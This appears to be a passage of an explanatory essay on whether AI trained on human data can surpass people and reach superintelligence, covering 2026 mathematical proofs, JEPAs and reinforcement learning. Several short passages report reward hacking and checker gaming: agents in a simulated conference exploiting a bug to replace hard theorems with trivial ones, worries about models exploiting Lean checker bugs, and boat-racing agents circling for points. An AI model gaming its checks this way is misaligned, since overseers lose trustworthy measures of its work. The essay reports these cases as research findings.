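Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this argument into a short proof. Suppose that k experts answer the same questions equally often, and that a model learns the probabilities of their answers perfectly and answers by drawing at random from them. Its expected score is then

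model's score = (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₖ) / k

A model that perfectly imitates a group of people performs at their average, which can't exceed the performance of the best person in the group. If three doctors diagnose 60%, 70% and 80% of cases correctly, a model that imitates each of them equally often gets 70%, which is worse than the best doctor. This proof is valid, so a model can surpass the people it learned from only if one of the proof's assumptions is false.

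### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a predictor may have to be more capable than the person it predicts. His best example involves hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program calculates from a text. Calculating a hash is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible, which is why websites store hashes of passwords instead of the passwords.

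Suppose a web page lists a hash followed by the phrase that produced it. The writer chose the phrase first and computed the hash in a fraction of a second, but a model reading from left to right gets the hash first and has to work out the phrase. If the phrase is six words picked at random from a list of 7,776, there are about 2 × 10²³ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about seven million years.

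Predicting ordinary text can also be harder than writing it. Researchers run an experiment before writing up the results, but a model has to predict those results without running it. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph, while the model gets one pass through its network for each token. To predict someone's arithmetic mistakes, it helps to know both the right answer and how that person tends to go wrong.

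This shows that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not that training will produce that improvement. One commenter on the essay objected that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system can reach. Hashes are an example. An almost correct phrase has a completely different hash, so gradient descent has no partial success to build on, and in practice a model treats the phrase as noise.

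Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes one reason to expect progress to stop at the human level, but gives little reason to expect it to continue. Another commenter thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped training models on human text alone.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the model draws its answers at random, but software can make it favour the most probable ones. A setting called temperature controls this. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

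Lowering a model's sampling temperature works like taking a vote, because it favors the most common choice. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in some position, while the other 60% split evenly among six bad moves. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates these players perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.25, the best move has a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and each bad move has a weight of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so the model plays the best move about 98% of the time.

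Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can surpass the people it learns from by training transformers of 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. The models were given the moves as text, without a board or the rules, and each was trained only on games between players rated up to a set maximum. At a temperature close to zero, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, which is the rating Lichess gives a new player. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

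The likely reason is that weak players make many different mistakes, which cancel out, while stronger players' choices are more alike. The researchers found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. They say a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with added noise, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000 player. When most players make the same mistake, a low temperature only makes the model repeat it every time. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

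### Combining what different people know

The proof also assumes that all the experts write equally often about everything. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both. If each writes 95% of the text about their own field, a model that imitates the text scores 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%, even without a low temperature. The advantage disappears if both write equally often about both fields.

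Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about invented people and places. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made different mistakes, the model got more than 80% right. They also considered questions that no expert could answer alone. One expert might record the name of a ruler's doctor, and another the doctor's home town. A model can name the home town of the ruler's doctor if it has learned to chain facts together. It is more likely to learn this when chaining is simpler than memorising every combination.

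People have made discoveries by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. A model trained on nearly all published research has far more such pairs of findings to draw on than any person, though it still needs a method for identifying which ones are worth testing.

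### Learning from a checker

The ceiling argument doesn't apply to a model trained by reinforcement learning with a checker scoring its outputs, because the model no longer has to imitate anyone. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the standard example. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself millions of times, without any human games, and then beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players.

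The rules of Go determine who won, but most tasks have no such rules for judging success. Yang and colleagues describe substitutes that developers use, such as another model's judgement, the model's own confidence or agreement among its answers. All of these can be wrong in ways that training exploits. A model and its judge may adapt to each other, so that scores keep rising while independent tests show no improvement.

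### The results of 2026

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually well. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step is explicit enough for a small program called the kernel to verify. This is a large part of why AI's clearest superhuman results are in mathematics. Those results vary enormously in how much computation and human direction they required.

| Result in 2026 | System | Search and human direction | Check |
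|---|---|---|---|
| Ten problems without progress for a decade (August) | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Under $2,000 per problem | Lean |
| Improved bound related to the Riemann hypothesis (August) | Claude | About 60 subagents, a day and a half | Two mathematicians and Lean |
| Breakdown of fluid flow under an outside force (September) | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Lean |
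| Results on more than 370 problems (October) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mostly one prompt per problem | Lean for about 45% of the papers |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude and Levent Alpöge | Months of expert guidance | Lean, with several independent checkers |

The low prices in August are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't reveal how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Anthropic's August result came from a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and, after a first run failed, to "believe in yourself". Claude produced 31 million tokens. The search behind the September result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, produced about 130 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes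 proof*, or roughly 4,000 times as many. Translating that proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes.

OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do without much human direction. Mowshowitz reported in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9%. The release contained 722 manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts", October 2026).

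Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and people had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

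The matrix multiplication result is the hardest to explain as an average of human opinion. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, so a model that followed the most common expert view would have given that answer. In "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2", published in November 2026, Andreas Maier described how an AI-generated proof established that the exponent is exactly 2.25. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again themselves. The November paper shows that no method can do better and formalises the exponent in Lean.

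### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a smooth estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

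Alpöge chose to take two ideas that worked together in a simple setting and adapt them to the primes, and he led Claude to the right setting for doing so. Claude then proposed many of the steps and got ahead of him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between these months of guided work and OpenAI's single prompts. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what a model can do with an expert than of what it can do alone.

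Outside mathematicians checked the proof within a day. The main risk with a proof this long is that it proves something slightly different from the intended statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put the standard statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

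People use several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that this became more urgent in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding such bugs and people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who had just built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, has never seen a model try this without being told to.

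The proof is correct, but nobody can yet explain it properly. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't fully prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas.

### Medicine and research judgement

Outside mathematics, "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compares the system MAI-DxO with a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The comparison with generalists favors the system, since a real patient with a baffling illness would see several specialists. The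 published cases had also already been diagnosed, so the system surpassed individual doctors rather than the profession. Combining many people's knowledge would produce this result.

Jaffe and Sherburn's "TasteVal" tested judgement about AI research. On eight open-ended tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Eight tasks is a small sample, but people often expected machines to lack the skill of choosing what to try next.

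### Is invention a different ability?

One can accept all these results and still think that models can't invent. In "LLMs can't jump", Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can deduce consequences from axioms but can't make the leap to new axioms. Zahavy starts from Albert Einstein's description of science, in which a scientist leaps from experience to new axioms, deduces their consequences, and compares these with experience again. Lean checks the deductions, but no logical rule leads from experience to the axioms. Einstein made the leap to general relativity partly by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no weight.

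Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test of this, The Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" (October 2026). Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The 1911 date makes this easier than it may sound, because by then Einstein had published his idea that a falling person feels no weight, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory.

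Genewein and colleagues imagine a harsher version of the test, in which a model is trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier, meaning that models acquire concepts people extracted from the world over centuries but may be unable to extract new ones themselves. Both tests would be hard to run fairly. Little text survives from before 1911, let alone before Newton, so a real model might fail just because it had too little to learn from.

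A race among mathematicians to find elliptic curves of high rank gives some support to the sceptics. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how rich its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. AI made the searches much more effective, but Quanta Magazine's "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (November 2026) points out that they used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

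The proofs show that a model can do more than repeat what people already believe, since the exponent 9/4 contradicted what many experts believed. Long proofs also usually need new intermediate concepts, and some of Claude's steps astonished Alpöge. But it will be hard to say how many of the ideas in the Riemann proof are new until somebody has distilled it.

However, each of these results began with a precise question that people had written down, and a program could check most of the answers. No program could have confirmed for a physicist in 1912 that curved spacetime was the right idea. We can therefore learn little from the proofs about whether a model could find new concepts in observations of the physical world, which is what Hassabis's test is about.

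In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can dismiss it as a problem that happened to be easy for AI. If he is right, models that couldn't make Einstein's leap could still do a great deal of intellectual work, including much of AI research.

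### From superhuman results to superintelligence

A system that can prove the hardest theorems but can't run a company isn't superintelligent by most definitions. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and all four could happen at once.

The most straightforward route is more scaling. They estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms make the same computation three times as effective. Together, these multiply effective computation by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years, there would be 10 billion times as much. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect costs to fall by a factor of four a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost under $1,000 in ten years.

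Chips, energy, investment and training data could all run short before then. More computation also helps only if the search is well directed, and even the best chess programs don't try every move. Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns from giving a single system more computation until someone finds a better method.

Better methods are another way forward, but hardly anyone can predict a paradigm shift. Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Once AI systems can do research, though, their number would increase 18-fold in little more than a year if it grew tenfold annually. That growth would speed up the thinking, but experiments would take just as long as before.

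Many human-level systems working together might also be superintelligent as a group, much as a research institute can solve problems that no member could solve alone. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations are an early example. Human groups benefit from dividing the work and from having members with different knowledge. Copies of one model can divide the work, but they are likely to share blind spots, and the chess experiment suggests that voting helps little when everyone makes the same mistake. We don't yet know how much variety different prompts and specialised training can add.

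In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. The statistician Irving John Good proposed in 1965 that this could cause an "intelligence explosion". How fast ability would grow depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. If the first doubling of ability took a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, ability could double any number of times within two years. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, ability would double only three times in the first seven years. Either way, growth would eventually run into limits, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, but nobody knows how soon.

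Scientific American noted that people still had to set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes counted as progress. TasteVal suggests that models are taking over the design of experiments, at least on small tasks. Deciding what counts as progress may be harder to hand over, a difficulty that Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. A self-improving process needs a measure of improvement, and no one has a reliable measure of general intelligence above the human level. Genewein and colleagues also consider it plausible that accidents or public opposition could lead to a deliberate slowdown, although competition between countries might override it.

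Evaluation seems the most serious of these obstacles, because the superhuman results so far are mostly in fields that already had a good checker. Even a good checker can fail under enough optimisation pressure. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard theorems for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but could not stop the cheating.

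## Would superintelligence need a different kind of system?

Every system behind the proofs of 2026 began as a text predictor. Researchers disagree about whether text predictors can also be developed into systems that run a company or invent new physics. Several well-known researchers have left the large laboratories to build other kinds of systems.

### Scaling, with or without new ideas

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports scaling laws. If they hold for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says the laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive ability, which overstates them. In the paper he links to, Kaplan and colleagues found a power law for loss. Ability grows exponentially over time only if developers keep multiplying computation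 and lower loss keeps improving ability at a similar rate, and no scaling law guarantees either.

By September Amodei was emphasising a different cause. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slowing AI development, that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If those systems are finding better training methods, progress no longer comes only from scaling the old ones.

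According to Transformer, Demis Hassabis thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, but he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Even so, in October he put AGI two to three years away, sooner than he had said before, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*.

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, called 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He said the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He argued that models generalise much worse than people, and described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and wins contests, and the other does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks today's models are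 more like the first.

### Predicting the car and ignoring the leaves

Yann LeCun objects to what language models predict. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) reports that he said in a speech in Seoul that next-word prediction works well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

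Suppose a camera films a car driving past some trees. A model that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to guess how every leaf will move, and much of its loss will come from those hopeless guesses. A JEPA never produces the frame. Its encoder turns each frame into a vector, and a second network, the predictor, tries to predict the next frame's vector from the current one. The encoder can drop the leaves, which only make prediction harder, and keep the car. The loss has two parts:

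loss = (distance between predicted and actual vectors)² + penalty for collapse

Without the penalty, the encoder could turn every frame into a vector of zeros, which would make the prediction perfect but the vectors useless. The penalty forces the vectors to spread out. In one version, each number in the vector must average 0 with a variance of 1, and no two numbers may be correlated.

If the predictor also receives an action, the system can use its predictions to plan. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. To move a cup, the software encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. It then predicts the results of many sequences of movements, carries out the first movement of the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and plans again. Meta reported that robot arms picked up and placed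 unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65% to 80% of the time.

That is a good result for so little robot data, but Transformer notes that this kind of planning has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's supporters hope it will extend to abstract goals such as entering a new market, where the steps are harder to define than arm movements.

JEPAs are one kind of world model. Others, such as Google's Genie 3, generate realistic pictures, though Genie 3's environments last only a few minutes. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, describes current general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. The internet has no ready-made archive of such video as it does of text, so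 data may be a bigger problem for world models than it has been for language models.

The term "world model" is also vague. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in 虎嗅网's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026) that it has come to mean whatever existing AI lacks, and that researchers don't know what such a model should represent or whether it would produce general intelligence.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun has a financial interest in the answer, since his start-up has raised about $1 billion for an alternative to language models. Amodei has at least as large a financial interest in language models.

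### Next-token prediction as a JEPA with poor pairs

In October 2026 Randall Balestriero and LeCun took the argument to text, where language models ought to be strongest. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* argues that next-token prediction is already a kind of JEPA, but one that learns from poor training pairs. The argument starts by writing the ordinary loss for one token in two parts:

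loss = −h(c) · w(y) + ln Σ e^(h(c) · w(v))

Here h(c) is the model's vector for the context c, and w(y) is the output vector for the correct next token y. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The first part of the loss falls as the context's vector lines up with the correct token's vector. The second part rises if the context's vector lines up with the vectors of all the tokens, so it acts like the penalty for collapse.

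The remaining difference is in the training pairs. A JEPA learns what the two items in each pair have in common. In next-token prediction, the pair is the beginning of a passage and its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun prefer to pair two descriptions of the same scene, such as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea". These share little wording, so the encoder has to rely on the scene.

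Balestriero and LeCun prove that, with ideal pairs, a text encoder and an image encoder trained separately learn the same arrangement of vectors, apart from a rotation. If both sets of pairs connect the same scenes, the two encoders are solving the same problem, so they reach the same solution. The proof assumes a finite number of scenes, unlimited data, and descriptions that identify their scene completely, whereas real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Balestriero and LeCun also concede that applying the theory to next-token prediction is only a heuristic, so they tested it.

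They trained text models with 109 million parameters on texts about 940 million web images, but not on the images themselves. They then compared each model with DINOv2, an image model trained without text. They measured the share of ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common, the same score Huh and colleagues used for the Platonic representation hypothesis.

| Text model | Parameters | Agreement with DINOv2 |
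|---|---|---|
| JEPA, pairs of texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| JEPA, two masked copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

The JEPA was trained on 116 billion tokens, compared with 15 to 18 trillion for the two large language models. Its score is an average of three training runs. A fourth run with a different setting scored only 0.121, but the average of all four, 0.168, is still the highest in the table.

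Balestriero and LeCun also report that training on good pairs takes 42 times fewer samples. The JEPA scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and the next-token model scored 0.111 after 900 million. The comparison is rough. Each JEPA sample contains three texts, so the JEPA used only 14 times less text. They also didn't test the next-token model earlier in its run, so it may have reached 0.109 well before 900 million samples. And they tuned the training settings only for the JEPA.

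A smaller experiment with captioned photographs shows that the objective matters as well as the data. A next-token model trained on single captions scored 0.042 when compared with an image JEPA. Giving it two captions of the same photograph in a row raised the score only to 0.043, while a text JEPA trained on such pairs scored 0.062. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the text JEPA's representation depended on the scene instead of the wording, compared with 61% for the next-token model.

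The source of the pairs is a more serious weakness. For the web images, two of the three texts came from an automatic captioner trained on images and text together. When the researchers instead used a paraphrase written from text alone, the score in one comparison fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The small JEPA's better results than Qwen and Llama therefore depend on captions by a model that was given the pictures. The comparison with next-token prediction on the same texts doesn't have this problem.

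In a follow-up, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) had a language model write the pairs. For example, they prompted it to imagine the scene behind a text and write a new description of it. A 109-million-parameter JEPA trained this way on Wikipedia agreed more closely with DINOv2 than language models with up to 284 billion parameters did. But the JEPA learned from texts written by a language model, so its small size understates the resources needed to build it.

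They also used JEPAs to connect a language model to physical simulations so that it could answer questions about them. The system finds written descriptions that match a simulation and adds them to the language model's prompt. With only ten labelled examples, it scored 66.2 on open questions, while a model that accepts images and was fine-tuned on the same examples scored 51.3. Replacing the matching descriptions with random ones lowered the system's score to 36.4.

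### What agreement with a vision model shows

A text model agrees with DINOv2 when it treats two captions as similar and DINOv2 treats the corresponding pictures as similar. This agreement is good evidence that the text model has learned something about scenes as well as words, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. The 109-million-parameter JEPA scores higher than Qwen2.5 72B, yet it turns text into a vector and can't write a sentence, while Qwen can write essays and solve mathematics problems. Herbst and colleagues also found that skill at mathematics made no significant difference to this agreement. Even the JEPA shares fewer than two neighbours in ten with DINOv2.

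The work's theory also doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the result of an action. These are the kind a robot needs, and they are the part of LeCun's programme that matters most for his argument about the physical world. The work supports a narrower claim, that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn which scenes resemble each other.

JEPAs also improve with scale, so this isn't an argument against scaling in general. Their success at matching captions to photographs rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a formula to some of their runs, and it predicted the results of 85 others about as accurately as repeating each run would have. But for runs four times as long as the longest one used to fit it, the formula predicted better results than the JEPAs with good pairs achieved.

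### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that instead of relying on human data, an AI system should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. It would do this over months or years, not just within single conversations. For example, a health assistant trained on human judgement learns which fitness plans look good to experts, while one that learned from experience would try a plan and measure how the user's sleep and resting heart rate changed.

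Waiting years for a final result would make learning very slow. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method in the 1980s, temporal difference learning, that avoids this by learning from changes in the system's own predictions:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, r is any immediate reward, and s′ is the next situation. γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. If a program estimates a 50% chance of winning a game, then 70% after the next move, with no immediate reward, γ = 1 and α = 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position from 0.50 to 0.52. It learns before the game ends and without human input. Dopamine signals in the brain follow a very similar pattern.

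AlphaZero is the best evidence for this approach. It learned chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Silver has since left DeepMind, and in April 2026 he raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a new company that has no product yet and aims to reach superintelligence without imitating human data.

Learning by trial and error is hard to extend from chess to everything else. A computer can play millions of games in a day, and the rules determine who won. An untrained agent in charge of a real company might take years to fail, and nobody would let it try a million times. A program also can't use what it learned about chess to predict how a protein folds, so any generality would have to come from the learning method.

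Choosing the right rewards is another difficulty. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that systems trained on human text absorb roughly normal human values, while the aims of a pure reinforcement learner are harder to predict. If he is right, Silver's route might be more dangerous than training on human text, even if it works.

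Current language models already use part of this approach when they learn from programs that check their answers. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. But AlphaProof began as a pretrained language model, so it is also what people who favour scaling current methods would recommend.

### Rules and concept graphs

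The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that scaling might already be near the point of diminishing returns. That forecast now looks wrong. His proposal to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, known as neurosymbolic AI, is easier to defend. A rule such as "x + 0 = x" holds for every number, but a network that has learned addition from examples may fail on an unusual example.

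DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a language model with a symbolic program. The program first deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If that isn't enough, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the program starts deducing again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the average for human gold medallists. A year and a half later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary prose, without a symbolic program. Explicit rules evidently weren't necessary for mathematics at that level, although they remain very useful for checking it.

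Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, thinks language models can't produce truly new ideas. He compares them to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has holes. He believes people think with a graph of concepts that changes as they learn. His company, Unreasonable Labs, wants to give AI systems something similar that can keep changing after training.

The company says its platform designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had also published papers on such structures for decades. The example is therefore weak evidence that Cao's system can invent something a language model can't.

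### What a survey of experts asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a panel report with a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field.

Since then, models have gone from failing nearly every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle to solving almost all of them, and they have settled famous problems in mathematics. Whether the respondents were wrong depends on what they meant by "current AI approaches", because reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning were only months old at the time. Events have largely supported those who meant that bigger text predictors wouldn't be enough. Those who meant to include reinforcement learning have more reason to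 reconsider. The published percentages don't distinguish these two groups.

### When is it still the same approach?

By late 2026 the leading systems contained something from each rival proposal. They learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, accepted images, and wrote and ran code. In 2025 Marcus argued that models that use a code interpreter had vindicated neurosymbolic AI. By that definition, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a neurosymbolic result, although a supporter of scaling would point out that a language model found many of the steps.

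One way to classify a system is to consider what it could still do without one of its parts. Without Lean, Claude could still have proposed steps towards the Riemann proof, but checking them would have been far harder. Without pretraining, reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to improve, because a network with random weights never solves a hard mathematics problem and so never earns a reward. By this test, today's systems are still language models with important additions. A system that learned everything from its own experience would be a different kind of system, even if it later learned to read.

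A change of architecture matters less than it might seem. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, to study new architectures. Replacing the transformer would mean changing more than scale, but LeCun and Silver would have the same objections to any other network trained mainly to predict human text, because they disagree with what it predicts and where its experience comes from. Sutskever's objection is about generalisation. A model could generalise badly whatever its data, and a better learning method might fix that while still training on text.

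These disagreements matter less if language models can do the research themselves. Marblestone points out that scaling doesn't have to solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model might invent a solution as a human researcher would. He doubts this will happen soon, since the model would have to come up with ideas beyond the methods that produced it. Amodei's account of the past few months suggests it may happen sooner. If a language model designed the first superintelligence and the design was a JEPA, LeCun would have been right about what kind of system superintelligence would be, and Amodei would have been right that language models would lead to it.
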